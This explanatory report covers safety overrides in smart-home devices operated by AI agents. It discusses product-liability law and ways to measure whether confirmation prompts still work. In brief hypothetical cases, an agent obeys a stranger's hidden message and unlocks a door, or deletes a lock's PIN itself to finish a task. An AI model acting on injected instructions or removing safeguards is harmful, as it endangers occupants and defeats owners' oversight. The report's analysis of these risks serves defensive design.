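| Who can set it | An adult, at the heater | They can see whether bedding is too close |
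| Sign and notice | End time on the heater, message to the other adult | Someone else can look in |
| Next use | Two-hour timer again | Nobody has to remember to restore it |

The weak point is the movement sensor, which could mistake a restless child for an adult who is awake. A more cautious design would chime every two hours and wait for a press. This takes the adult as much effort as the original timer, but the room doesn't go cold if they respond in time.

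If the adult tells the agent to keep the room warm until six, the agent should point them to the button on the heater instead of sending a new start command every two hours. If the boiler is still broken a week later, the household needs a safer source of heat rather than another extension.

### Owners, housemates and guests

Owners can fairly object that they know their own homes and that a maker should not overrule them. In the forum thread *Google Assistant 2fa*, the owner of a Eufy doorbell called its PIN "very cumbersome" and could not remove it, even with two-factor login turned off in the maker's app. Someone in that position may stop using the feature or find a cruder way around it, as many drivers did when they unplugged their seat belt interlock sensors. That kind of workaround does not expire on its own, and a passenger may never know about it.

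But an owner can accept a risk only for themselves. A child in the next room, a guest or the family upstairs never agreed to a heater without a timer. Not every hazard needs their consent, since nobody thinks a guest should be able to veto steep stairs. They can still reasonably expect not to face a serious danger that the owner has created and they have no way of noticing.

How far a maker should restrict an override therefore depends on who could be hurt. A person living alone who turns off their own door PIN mostly risks their own belongings, so the maker has little reason to make them renew that choice. A heater fire in an apartment building can kill neighbors who never saw the heater's warning light or message. The case for a minimum level of protection that users can't switch off is much stronger for the heater, provided that people don't respond by bypassing it.

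An example with invented numbers illustrates how much that condition matters. Suppose 20% of owners would permanently defeat a heater timer that had no override, leaving 20% of heater nights unprotected. Suppose also that with a temporary override, 5% would still defeat the timer, and half of the others would extend it on ten nights of a 150-night winter. About 8% of nights would then be unprotected, so the override is the better choice unless fewer than about 8% of owners would have defeated the stricter timer. This comparison understates the override's benefit, because it counts a night with an adult awake beside the heater as no safer than one with the timer disabled and everyone asleep.

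## Who is liable when a user has disabled a safety feature

If someone is hurt after an owner switches off a safeguard, the owner and the device's maker may each blame the other. Courts have handled such disputes about factory machines, saws and farm equipment for decades, but rulings about household PINs, prompts or agents are hard to find. Much of the argument is about foreseeable misuse, which is use the maker did not intend but could reasonably have expected.

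### Design defects and warnings in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. Many state courts consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1998. It binds nobody until a court adopts it. Section 2 describes three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a lock that left the factory with a faulty chip.
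- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe".
- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out had the same result.

Disputes about a deleted PIN will mostly concern the product's design and warnings. A jury judging the design can weigh the size and likelihood of the risk, the warnings, what consumers expect, and how an alternative design would affect cost, usefulness and repair.

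Under an earlier Restatement, a maker could assume that people would read and heed a warning, so a product that was safe for anyone who obeyed its label was not defective. The 1998 version rejects this rule. Its comments state that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design", because people may not see them, may not be paying attention, or may have too little reason to comply, which are also the reasons safety prompts fail.

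In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court applied the newer approach to a man who had ignored every instruction on a label. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tire to a 16.5-inch rim, which he thought was 16 inches, when the tire exploded. The label forbade this combination in capital letters, beside a picture of a worker thrown into the air. An expert testified that a stronger wire in the tire's edge would have prevented the injury. Competitors were using such wire by the early 1980s, and Goodrich adopted it a year after making this tire. The jury put all the blame on Goodrich, and the court upheld the finding of a defect, treating the label as one factor for the jury to weigh.

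The Restatement's comments extend the maker's duty to "foreseeable product misuse, alteration, and modification", according to In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* But the Restatement leaves causation and the injured person's own fault to local law, according to the article *Restatement Third, Torts*. Most states use comparative fault, in which a jury divides responsibility by percentage and the injured person's share reduces the award. A few states, including Maryland, still bar a negligence claim if the injured person was careless.

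Makers also have two defenses that can defeat a claim completely, according to the national summary in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Keenan, Graham and Berglund, 2026). One applies when someone materially altered the product after it left the maker and the alteration caused the injury. The other applies when the user misused the product in a way the maker could not have foreseen. States disagree about whether makers also have a defense when the alteration was foreseeable, and New York's rule is unusually favorable to them.

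### The hole in the safety gate

New York's rule rests on Chief Judge Cooke's 1980 decision in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*. Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked at a plastics factory for about three weeks when a molding machine crushed his hand. Reed-Prentice had built the machine with a gate in front of the molds and interlocks that stopped it from running while the gate was open. The factory wanted to mold beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which was impossible with the gate intact, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window, and Robinson's hand went through it.

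Reed-Prentice knew about the practice. Its representatives had seen the same hole in other machines at the factory, and the company had written to the customer to complain about the holes and refuse any change to the gate. The jury assigned Reed-Prentice 40% of the fault.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, dismissed the case. It held that a manufacturer must deliver a product that is safe when sold, but is not responsible if someone later destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Cooke contrasted this with foreseeable uses of an unaltered product. For example, people pry open cans with screwdrivers, so the manufacturer must make the shank strong enough for that. Cooke thought a duty to prevent all tampering would make manufacturers liable for every injury involving their products.

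The dissenting judge pointed out that this was the fourth such machine the factory had bought, at $28,000 each, and that the factory had repeatedly asked for a gate that suited its work. According to expert testimony, controls that kept both of the operator's hands busy would have cost $200, and a different gate $400 to $500. The design would have failed the German accident insurers' procedure for rating machine guards early on, because nobody could do the job without defeating the guard, but under *Robinson* that does not make the manufacturer liable.

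### A guard that was meant to come off

Six years later, the same court limited the rule in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.* (1986), which concerned a forklift sold with an overhead guard that users could detach. Federal appeals judge Calabresi recounts in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1998) that a roll of paper fell on the operator's head while the guard was off. The New York Court of Appeals let the claim go to a jury. A plaintiff can overcome the *Robinson* defense by proving that the maker purposefully built the product so that people could use it without the safeguard.

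This exception seems to fit a voice PIN better than *Robinson* does. An owner who deletes a PIN uses a menu that the maker designed, labelled and tested, and the lock then works as the maker intended it to without a PIN. By contrast, the owner who considered hiding a garage door behind a script called "Make me a ham sandwich" was closer to the factory in *Robinson*, which altered its machine with a saw.

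An injured person who overcomes the defense still has to persuade a jury that a lock with a removable PIN is not reasonably safe, and the maker can reply that ordinary locks have never had a PIN.

### The missing guard and the missing label

In 1993, Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old in his first week at a grocery store, lost his right hand and lower forearm in a meat grinder. Hobart had sold the machine in 1961 with a guard but no warning against using it without one. According to Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, three rivets held the guard on for more than 30 years, until the store removed it a few weeks before the accident. Hobart had learned that many customers removed these guards, and it began putting warnings on its grinders in 1962.

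The trial judge dismissed the design claim but let the jury consider the missing warning. On appeal, the federal court asked New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, whether a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn about an alteration when *Robinson* protected it from a design claim. The Court of Appeals answered yes in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), reasoning that the arguments against making manufacturers design around every later alteration are weaker, or absent, when the only question is whether to warn.

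In its final ruling in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation*, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that a warning can also tell people about a safer way to do the same thing. This was its answer to Hobart's argument that everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous. A new employee might not know that the grinder came with a guard and that he could ask for it, just as a driver who sees a steep hill might not know that a flatter road exists. The court also presumed that the missing warning had helped cause the injury, unless Hobart could produce evidence that it had not.

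Hobart had little money at stake because the first jury assigned it 5% of the fault and the store 95%. A second jury then found Liriano one-third responsible for his own injury.

For a connected device, the more important point may be when the duty to warn ends. Calabresi cites a 1984 New York ruling that the duty can continue after the sale if the maker learns of new dangers. Hobart would have had trouble finding the owner of a 30-year-old grinder. But a lock maker whose servers store each customer's settings can see who has deleted the PIN, and could message those customers on the day it lets agents control the lock.

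Bowbeer, then a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M, and Killoran criticize the presumption about causation. They see little reason to assume that one more label would have saved Liriano's hand, because he could not read English and the grinder was already missing an earlier label that told users to keep their fingers out. Evidence that people approve prompts by reflex supports their objection. But a manufacturer that proves nobody reads its warnings also weakens its own claim that a warning made the product safe.

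### The shield that kept breaking

*Robinson* assumes that the safeguard was sound when the maker sold it. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) considered a safeguard that may not have been sound. Peter Smith, a grape farmer, owned a tractor-driven post-hole digger with a plastic shield over a rotating joint. The shield hit the ground during deep drilling, broke loose several times, and finally would not stay on. Smith threw it away and did not replace it, because a new one was "only going to get bent up, broke up, and tore off again." A replacement cost $40 and took at most half an hour to fit.

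Gary Hoover, a friend of Smith's, borrowed the digger in 2004 without knowing that a shield was missing. His 16-year-old stepdaughter, Jessica Bowers, was steadying the machine when it caught her jacket and tore off her right arm.

The jury awarded about $8.8 million and assigned 35% of the fault to the distributor, 30% to the manufacturer, 2% to the dealer, 30% to Smith and 3% to the stepfather. The Court of Appeals upheld the verdict. Smith had removed a shield that no longer protected anyone, and the jury could blame its design, whereas the factory in *Robinson* had bypassed a working guard to suit itself. The shield's supplier had frozen a shield and struck it once, and had pushed once on a shield with 270 pounds of force. Nobody had tested what happened when the shield hit the ground, although one of the manufacturer's engineers admitted that this had occurred in field trials.

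Abdus-Salaam did not accept that every safeguard has to last as long as the machine, but wrote that owners "should not be required to continually replace defective safety components", even cheap ones. The dissenting judge thought the ruling made *Robinson* meaningless, because the digger was safe with its shield on and the farmer had ignored the manual and the warning labels.

Lawyers for an injured guest might try to extend *Hoover* to safeguards that annoy people. If a speaker mishears the correct PIN so often that many owners delete it, the lawyers could compare the PIN to a shield that keeps breaking. That argument is plausible when the safeguard has stopped working for the household. It is weaker when the PIN works and the owner merely dislikes saying it, because the *Hoover* majority stressed that *Robinson* still protects a maker when someone disables a sound safety feature. Courts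 continue to apply *Robinson* that way. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* (2024) describes another case about a removed grinder guard, which the plaintiff lost because no evidence showed that the maker meant people to use the machine without it.

### Other states

Some states give makers less protection. Arizona's statute, which Cooke cited in *Robinson*, makes an alteration a defense only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A maker whose own app lets users turn off a safety feature would struggle to meet that test.

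Maryland law has been more favorable to makers who warn clearly. In *Hood v. Ryobi*, a 1999 federal appeal under Maryland law reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, Wilson Hood bought a miter saw whose guards prevented it from cutting through a thick piece of wood. He undid four screws, removed the guards and made the cut, then kept working without them for about 20 minutes until the blade flew off and severed part of his thumb. The saw and its manual carried at least seven warnings against using it without the guards, and he had read most of them. He said he had thought the guards only kept fingers and clothing away from the blade.

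The court ruled for Ryobi. It refused to require a more detailed label, partly because longer labels are harder to read, and held that a maker need not predict that a customer will defy a clear warning. But it distinguished Hood's "affirmative steps" from ordinary lapses of attention, where a warning might not excuse the maker of an unguarded saw. Deleting a PIN through three menus looks like an affirmative step, while tapping "yes" on the twentieth prompt of the day looks more like a lapse.

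### Benavides v. Tesla

The most prominent recent case about a user's misuse of automation arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. He dropped his phone and bent to find it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

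Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, so later rulings may have changed the outcome.

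The jury held Tesla partly responsible even though it had heard that the driver looked away, that Tesla's instructions forbade this, and that his foot overrode the automation. A jury verdict does not bind other courts, and driving differs from answering a prompt, but the outcome suggests that an owner's approval may not end a case against a lock maker.

### The European Union's new liability directive

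Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. If an agent released in 2027 controls a lock sold in 2024, the new rules cover the agent and the old rules still cover the lock.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It also covers digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, and gives the example of a voice assistant that controls other products. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. Someone who runs a free home platform might have nobody to sue over a fault in it, but a company that sells a product containing the same code is responsible for that product.

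A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 7 lists circumstances for courts to consider, several of which bear on disabled safeguards:

- They consider reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's introduction explains that this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine user's lapse of concentration or the behavior of children.
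- They consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people will connect to this one. For a lock sold in 2027, an AI agent is an obvious candidate.
- If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they consider whether it failed to do so. A smoke alarm clearly qualifies, and a lock arguably does.

The introduction adds that a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe, which is close to the American Restatement's position.

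The directive differs most sharply from *Robinson* in when it judges a product's safety. New York judges a design as of the day the product leaves the manufacturer. Under the directive, a maker that can still supply software updates keeps control of the product, and courts judge safety up to the moment that control ends. The maker cannot escape liability by proving that the lock was safe on the day of sale if the defect came from a later update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep it safe. If a maker learns in 2029 that strangers are tricking agents into opening its locks, its failure to respond could be a defect.

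Under the directive, a court may reduce or cancel the maker's liability if the injured person was partly to blame. If a third party was partly to blame, the maker still owes the injured person the full amount, but can try to recover some of it from the third party under national law. Makers cannot contract out of any of these rules.

Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, courts presume that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

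### Foreseeable misuse in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

Two EU safety laws require companies to plan for misuse before selling a product. Neither gives people who are harmed a right to compensation, but under the liability directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside an AI system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems have to assess the risks of such misuse. They also have to design the systems for human oversight and account for overseers' tendency to rely too much on the output. Most household agents probably fall outside the high-risk category, but one might qualify if it acted as a safety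 component of a product that needs an independent safety assessment.

As adopted in 2024, the Act's high-risk rules were to apply from August 2, 2026, or from August 2, 2027 for AI in products already covered by other safety laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so designers should check the current text.

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. Its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse is similar, covering use that the instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Makers must remove hazards through design where they can, then add guards that are not easy to bypass, and rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. The regulation is relevant to powered garage doors and gates, but most electrical household appliances, such as ovens and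 heaters, come under other laws.

### One deleted PIN under both systems

Suppose an owner finds a lock's voice PIN tiresome and deletes it. The app warns, "Anyone who can speak to your assistant will be able to unlock this door," and the owner taps "Remove PIN". A year later the owner connects an AI agent. A stranger posing as a courier sends a message. The agent reads it and unlocks the door, and the stranger comes in and injures a guest. The guest sues the lock's maker.

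| Issue | New York | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Does deleting the PIN protect the maker? | Probably not by itself, because the maker supplied the setting | Probably not, because the maker foresaw the change and still controls the software |
| Does the warning protect the maker? | It helps, but a jury weighs it against safer designs | It cannot make a defective lock safe |
| When does the design have to be safe? | On the day of sale, though a duty to warn may continue | Until the maker gives up control, including over updates |
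| Does the owner's carelessness reduce what the maker owes the guest? | Partly, depending on the type of damages | No, but the maker can seek a contribution from the owner |

The guest's best argument under either system is that a better design would have cost the maker little. The maker could have kept requiring the PIN from agents while letting people in the room unlock the door without it, or blocked agents from unlocking the door at all. Google's ban on unlocking through Home MCP would help the guest show that blocking agents is practical, much as the competitors' tires helped Martinez.

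The warning also has a gap, because it mentions people who speak to the assistant but not written messages from outside, and the agent acted on one of those. The owner may never have considered that risk, and the app's designers may not have either if they wrote the text before agents could use the lock. Under the reasoning in *Liriano*, a useful warning would also have named a safer alternative, such as keeping the PIN requirement for agents only. The guest, meanwhile, received no warning from the app. According to the Second Circuit, New York courts consider what the injured person knew rather than what the employer knew, and the sleeping guest knew nothing about the PIN.

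The maker's best defense is that the owner made a deliberate choice about their own front door, after a plain warning, and then connected an agent the maker had not supplied. A court that followed *Hood* might accept this, although Hood had removed the guards himself and the guest removed nothing. The maker could also blame the agent's developer, whose software wrongly opened the door in response to a stranger's message. The guest can also sue the developer, and can sue the owner for negligence. Robinson probably could not have sued his employer, because workers' compensation laws usually bar such suits, but no such law protects a host.

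The intruder's crime probably does not relieve everyone else of liability. Courts often excuse a careless party when an unforeseeable crime intervenes, but a break-in is foreseeable because locks are meant to prevent one. In *Chianese v. Meier* (2002), an intruder had attacked a tenant in a badly secured building, and New York's highest court let the landlord share the fault with the attacker instead of bearing it all.

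How much the maker owes depends on how the law divides liability. Suppose the guest's losses are $1 million, with $400,000 in medical bills and lost pay and $600,000 for pain and suffering. A jury assigns 20% of the fault to the maker, 20% to the agent's developer, 30% to the owner and 30% to the intruder. In New York, a defendant with half the fault or less generally owes only its own share of the pain and suffering, here $120,000, but may have to pay all of the medical bills and lost pay if the others cannot. The maker would owe between $200,000 and $520,000. In the EU, a maker whose defective lock helped cause the same injury would owe the guest the full $1 million and would then have to try to recover the others' shares from them.

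If the intruder had injured the owner instead, the owner's decision to delete the PIN would count directly against the claim in both systems, and an EU court could reduce the award to zero.

### Whether a reflexive click counts as consent

Courts do not appear to have decided whether approving a prompt by habit counts as consent to what the device then does. The answer may depend on the legal question at issue.

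American courts often enforce contract terms that people accepted without reading, if the screen made clear what they were agreeing to. A maker might argue by analogy that an owner who taps "Allow" has accepted the result. But the guest never tapped anything, and courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that excuse a company from liability for injuring a consumer.

A maker could instead argue that the owner knowingly accepted the risk. That defense traditionally requires the owner to have understood the particular danger and chosen to face it. An owner who tapped before reading the word "heater" did not understand the danger and so could not have chosen to face it. A log that records only the tap cannot show what the owner understood, though it might show that they answered in half a second or that the same household had approved the previous 300 requests.

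Carelessness is easier to prove than consent, because a person can be careless without knowing the danger. A jury could find the owner at fault for approving a prompt without reading it and reduce the owner's award. The owner could respond that the maker sent dozens of pointless prompts and should have expected people to get into the habit of approving them unread. The Restatement's comments on inattentive users and the EU directive's reference to lapses of concentration support that response, but neither was written about approval prompts.

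"Always allow" is harder to classify because it takes one tap, like a lapse of attention, but permanently removes a safeguard, as Hood did with his screwdriver. A maker that puts it beside "Allow" and makes it equally easy to press will find it difficult to argue that the tap was a deliberate alteration. A maker has better evidence of a real choice if it requires the owner to open a settings page, prove who they are and read a short statement of the consequence.

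Several other questions seem just as open:

- If the agent deletes the PIN itself while trying to finish a task, has the user altered the product, or has the agent malfunctioned?
- If the maker's own records show that 40% of owners delete the PIN within a month, does that prove that the PIN was badly designed, or only that owners accept the risk?
- If a stranger's hidden instruction causes the agent to unlock the door, should a court treat this as an unforeseeable crime or as a known weakness of agents?
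- In the United States, is an agent a product at all? In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of a chatbot app, but courts have not settled the point for software in general.

Makers have an incentive not to record how often people override a safeguard. Such records could help an injured person prove that the maker foresaw the danger, so a cautious lawyer might advise against collecting them. In the EU, a court can presume a defect if a company withholds relevant evidence, but this does not penalize a company that never collected the data. In *Hoover*, however, the companies' failure to test the shield against the ground became part of the case against them.

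## Measuring whether confirmations still work

People can keep answering a safety prompt long after it has stopped protecting anyone. To show that it still works, a designer needs evidence that people refuse harmful requests, and refuse them more often than harmless ones.

### Six measures and what they miss

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate: share of harmful requests refused | Whether the prompt stops harm | Whether people also refuse much of what they wanted |
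| Approval rate: share of all requests approved | How often the prompt changes the outcome | Whether the approvals were right |
| Time to answer | Whether people had time to read | Whether they read or understood |
| Share of users who have overridden the safeguard | How many homes have lost the protection | Whether the prompt works in the other homes |
| Cancellations within the undo window | Mistakes that someone noticed | Mistakes that nobody noticed |
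| Harm found afterwards | Failures that did real damage | Much about a new design, since serious harm is rare |

The catch rate is closest to what a designer wants to know, but it is hard to measure because ordinary logs don't record which requests were harmful. The other measures are easier to collect but also easier to misread.

Studies of hospital software show that dismissal or approval rates alone are a poor measure of whether prompts work. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescription alerts. Clinicians dismissed between 46% and 96% of the alerts, and experts later judged between 29% and 100% of the dismissals appropriate. In one intensive care study, clinicians dismissed 92% of drug-interaction alerts, and reviewers considered 82% of those dismissals appropriate. In another, clinicians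 dismissed about 87%, and reviewers considered none appropriate, though the two studies may have used different criteria. A home platform could adapt this method by asking adults to review a sample of the actions they approved last week.

The time someone takes to answer a prompt is a weak guide to any single decision. *Intercepting wrong patient orders* describes a dialog box that asked hospital staff to verify the patient before placing an order. Staff viewed it for an average of 4.9 seconds when they then reported having the wrong patient, and 4.1 seconds otherwise, but with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, the two groups overlapped almost completely. The box still reduced wrong-patient orders, by 30% immediately and by about 25% after two years, although each mistake avoided took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, spread over roughly 1,300 boxes.

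Designers should combine the catch rate with the share of households that switch the prompt off. Suppose 100 households catch 40% of harmful requests. Then the 30 most impatient switch the prompt off, and the other 70 catch 50%. The measured catch rate has risen, but the 100 households together now catch only 35%.

Harm found afterwards accumulates slowly. If 1,000 homes use a heater for a year without a fire, the true rate could still be as high as about three fires per 1,000 homes a year, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. When harm occurs, investigators can sort it by cause, as Zhong and colleagues did with reports about coding agents.

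### Learning from cancelled commands

Hospitals have used quick cancellations to measure ordering errors. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes measures that detect when a clinician places an order, cancels it within minutes and then places a corrected one. The element that changed, such as the patient or the dose, indicates the type of mistake. To check a measure, researchers phone clinicians within six hours and ask what happened, without suggesting that anyone made an error. For the wrong-frequency measure, 130 of 151 events (86%) were wrong-frequency errors.

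The equivalent at home is an adult who stops the bedroom heater after two minutes and starts the one in the office. In that case the agent probably chose the wrong room, whereas an adult who only stops the heater may have changed their mind. A platform could ask a sample of these households what happened before it relies on the pattern.

A drop in cancellations could mean that the agent has improved or that people have stopped reading the notices, so cancellations are more useful for comparing designs over the same period. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and Schechter (2013) reported a randomized trial in which making clinicians re-enter the patient's details significantly reduced wrong-patient orders. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found that, in a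 children's hospital system, the odds of an order being cancelled and redirected were 40% lower when the record included a photo of the patient.

### What signal detection theory adds

People may approve nearly everything because they can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or because they can but are reluctant to say no. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, measures these separately. It assumes that each request arouses some degree of suspicion, that harmful requests arouse more on average, and that a person refuses once suspicion passes a certain level. Sensitivity (*d′*) is how far apart the harmful and harmless requests are in the person's mind. The criterion (*c*) is how much suspicion it takes to make the person refuse:

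*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

*H* is the catch rate and *F* is the share of harmless requests refused. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(3%) is −1.88. A *d′* of zero means the person can't tell the two kinds of request apart, and a positive *c* means they lean toward approving.

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and users of its coding agent refuse 3% of all permission prompts. Treating nearly all of those prompts as harmless gives:

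*d′* = −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78

*c* = −½ × (−1.10 − 1.88) = 1.49

If someone with this sensitivity saw a harmful and a harmless request side by side, they would pick out the harmful one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They are also strongly biased toward approving requests.

These two percentages come from different groups, so the result is only an illustration. If the testers refused 1% of harmless prompts, their *d′* would be 1.23, and if they refused 10%, it would be 0.18. A proper estimate needs both rates from the same people.

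The table compares that result with three imaginary reviewers, assuming that one request in 500 is harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | *d′* | *c* | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at random, rarely | 3% | 3% | 0 | 1.88 | 97.0% |
| Anthropic's two figures combined | 13.6% | 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 | 97.0% |
| Reads carefully | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 | 96.9% |
| Refuses at random, often | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 | 40.0% |

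Three of these reviewers have almost the same approval rate, but their catch rates range from 3% to 60%. The catch rate can also mislead, because the last reviewer catches 60% of harmful requests without being able to recognize any of them.

The distinction affects what a designer should fix. At a *d′* of 0.78, people could catch 60% of harmful requests only by also refusing about 30% of harmless ones, so urging them to be more cautious would mostly block actions they wanted. They need a prompt that makes harmful requests easier to tell from harmless ones. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment with a fake software publisher, having to retype the publisher's name raised *d′* from about 0.05 to 0.72. A large "no" button may only shift the criterion.

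### Why rare harm makes people say yes

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had a large effect on the criterion, meaning that people needed more evidence before they reported a target. It had no significant effect on sensitivity, which is the ability to tell targets from other items.

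The shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right, probably because they were repeatedly told that there had been nothing to find. A household gets similar feedback each time an adult approves a prompt and nothing bad happens. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias. Searching an image also differs from judging a prompt about a heater. Still, the finding suggests that people will lean toward approval as an agent becomes more reliable.

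### Planting harmful requests

To measure a catch rate directly, a designer can plant harmful requests that never run, as Anthropic did in its experiment. In a home, a test could work like this:

1. The designer writes requests that resemble real failures, such as "Start the space heater in the empty bedroom?", and has the platform block the command whatever the answer.
2. The platform sends the request at a random time as an extra prompt. If it replaced a real one, an action the household wanted might not happen.
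3. It records whether the adult approved the request, refused it or left it unanswered, and how long they took.
4. It immediately explains that the request was a test and states what the device is actually doing.
5. It keeps the answer out of any system that learns the household's preferences.

Unanswered requests need a separate count. Suppose adults refuse 20 of 100 planted requests, approve 50 and leave 30 unanswered. The catch rate is 20% if it includes all requests, or 29% if it includes only those that people answered. An unanswered request does not show that anyone read the prompt, even if the heater stays off.

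Some tests are too dangerous or upsetting to run. A fake request to unlock the door for a stranger at two in the morning could terrify someone, and a fake request to light the gas fire could make a parent drive home too fast.

### Fictitious threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted images to test security officers for decades. Threat image projection adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the image was fictitious. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without it.

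Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 officers at a European airport. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An officer who scored one standard deviation above average on the fictitious threats had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

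But officers found a larger share of the fictitious threats than of the real ones, so the tests overstated the officers' performance. One cause is that some projected images look artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws in about one image in six. It estimated that without poorly aligned images, officers would have missed 12.8% of the threats instead of 11.7%. A planted household request with odd wording would also inflate the catch rate.

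Testing can also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.7% to 74.4%. Most of the gain was for the letter the researchers planted more often (70.5% to 78.9%), and the gain for the other letter was not significant. So planted heater requests might make people more alert to real requests for the heater but not for the front door.

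Becker and colleagues also cite research finding that airports that had adopted threat image projection detected more threats than those that had not. Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies in an earlier study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more effective than having two people screen each image.

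Planted tests are more useful in homes for measuring attention than for improving it, because households could not repeat the students' training. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, planted targets raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. A household that received fake dangerous requests that often would soon switch them off.

### How many tests a designer needs

The number of tests needed to estimate a catch rate *p* to within a margin *E*, with 95% confidence, is

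*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *E*²

Estimating a catch rate near 15% with a margin of five percentage points takes about 196 tests (3.84 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.0025). A margin of three points takes about 545. For a catch rate near 50%, a five-point margin takes about 385.

A household that got one planted request a month would take more than 16 years to reach 196 tests, so designers have to pool results across households. Testing 196 households once each is best, because answers from the same home tend to resemble each other. With four tests per home and a correlation of 0.3 between answers from the same home (an invented but plausible figure), the designer would need about 372 tests in 93 homes for the same precision.

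A pooled result can show whether a design works, but it is weak evidence about a particular family. Even at the airport, it took about 100 tests to rank officers with the minimum reliability psychologists usually accept. Buser and colleagues recommend more tests if the score has consequences for the officer.

### Consent and distrust

People can agree to occasional tests without knowing when they will come. Airport officers, for example, know that the system monitors them. In a home, everyone who might receive a planted request should agree to the tests, including adults who did not install the system. They should also know who can see the results, since a controlling partner could use a low score against them, as could a company's lawyers after an accident. Volunteers may be more careful than other users, in which case their catch rate will overstate the rate for all customers.

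The more serious risk is that people will dismiss real dangers as tests. Suppose the agent makes one dangerous mistake every 250 days and the platform plants a test request every 30 days. About eight in nine alarming prompts would then be tests, and an adult who assumed so would usually be right. With one test a year, only about 40% of alarming prompts would be tests. Buser and colleagues mention a related danger at airports, where officers may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports no fictitious threat.

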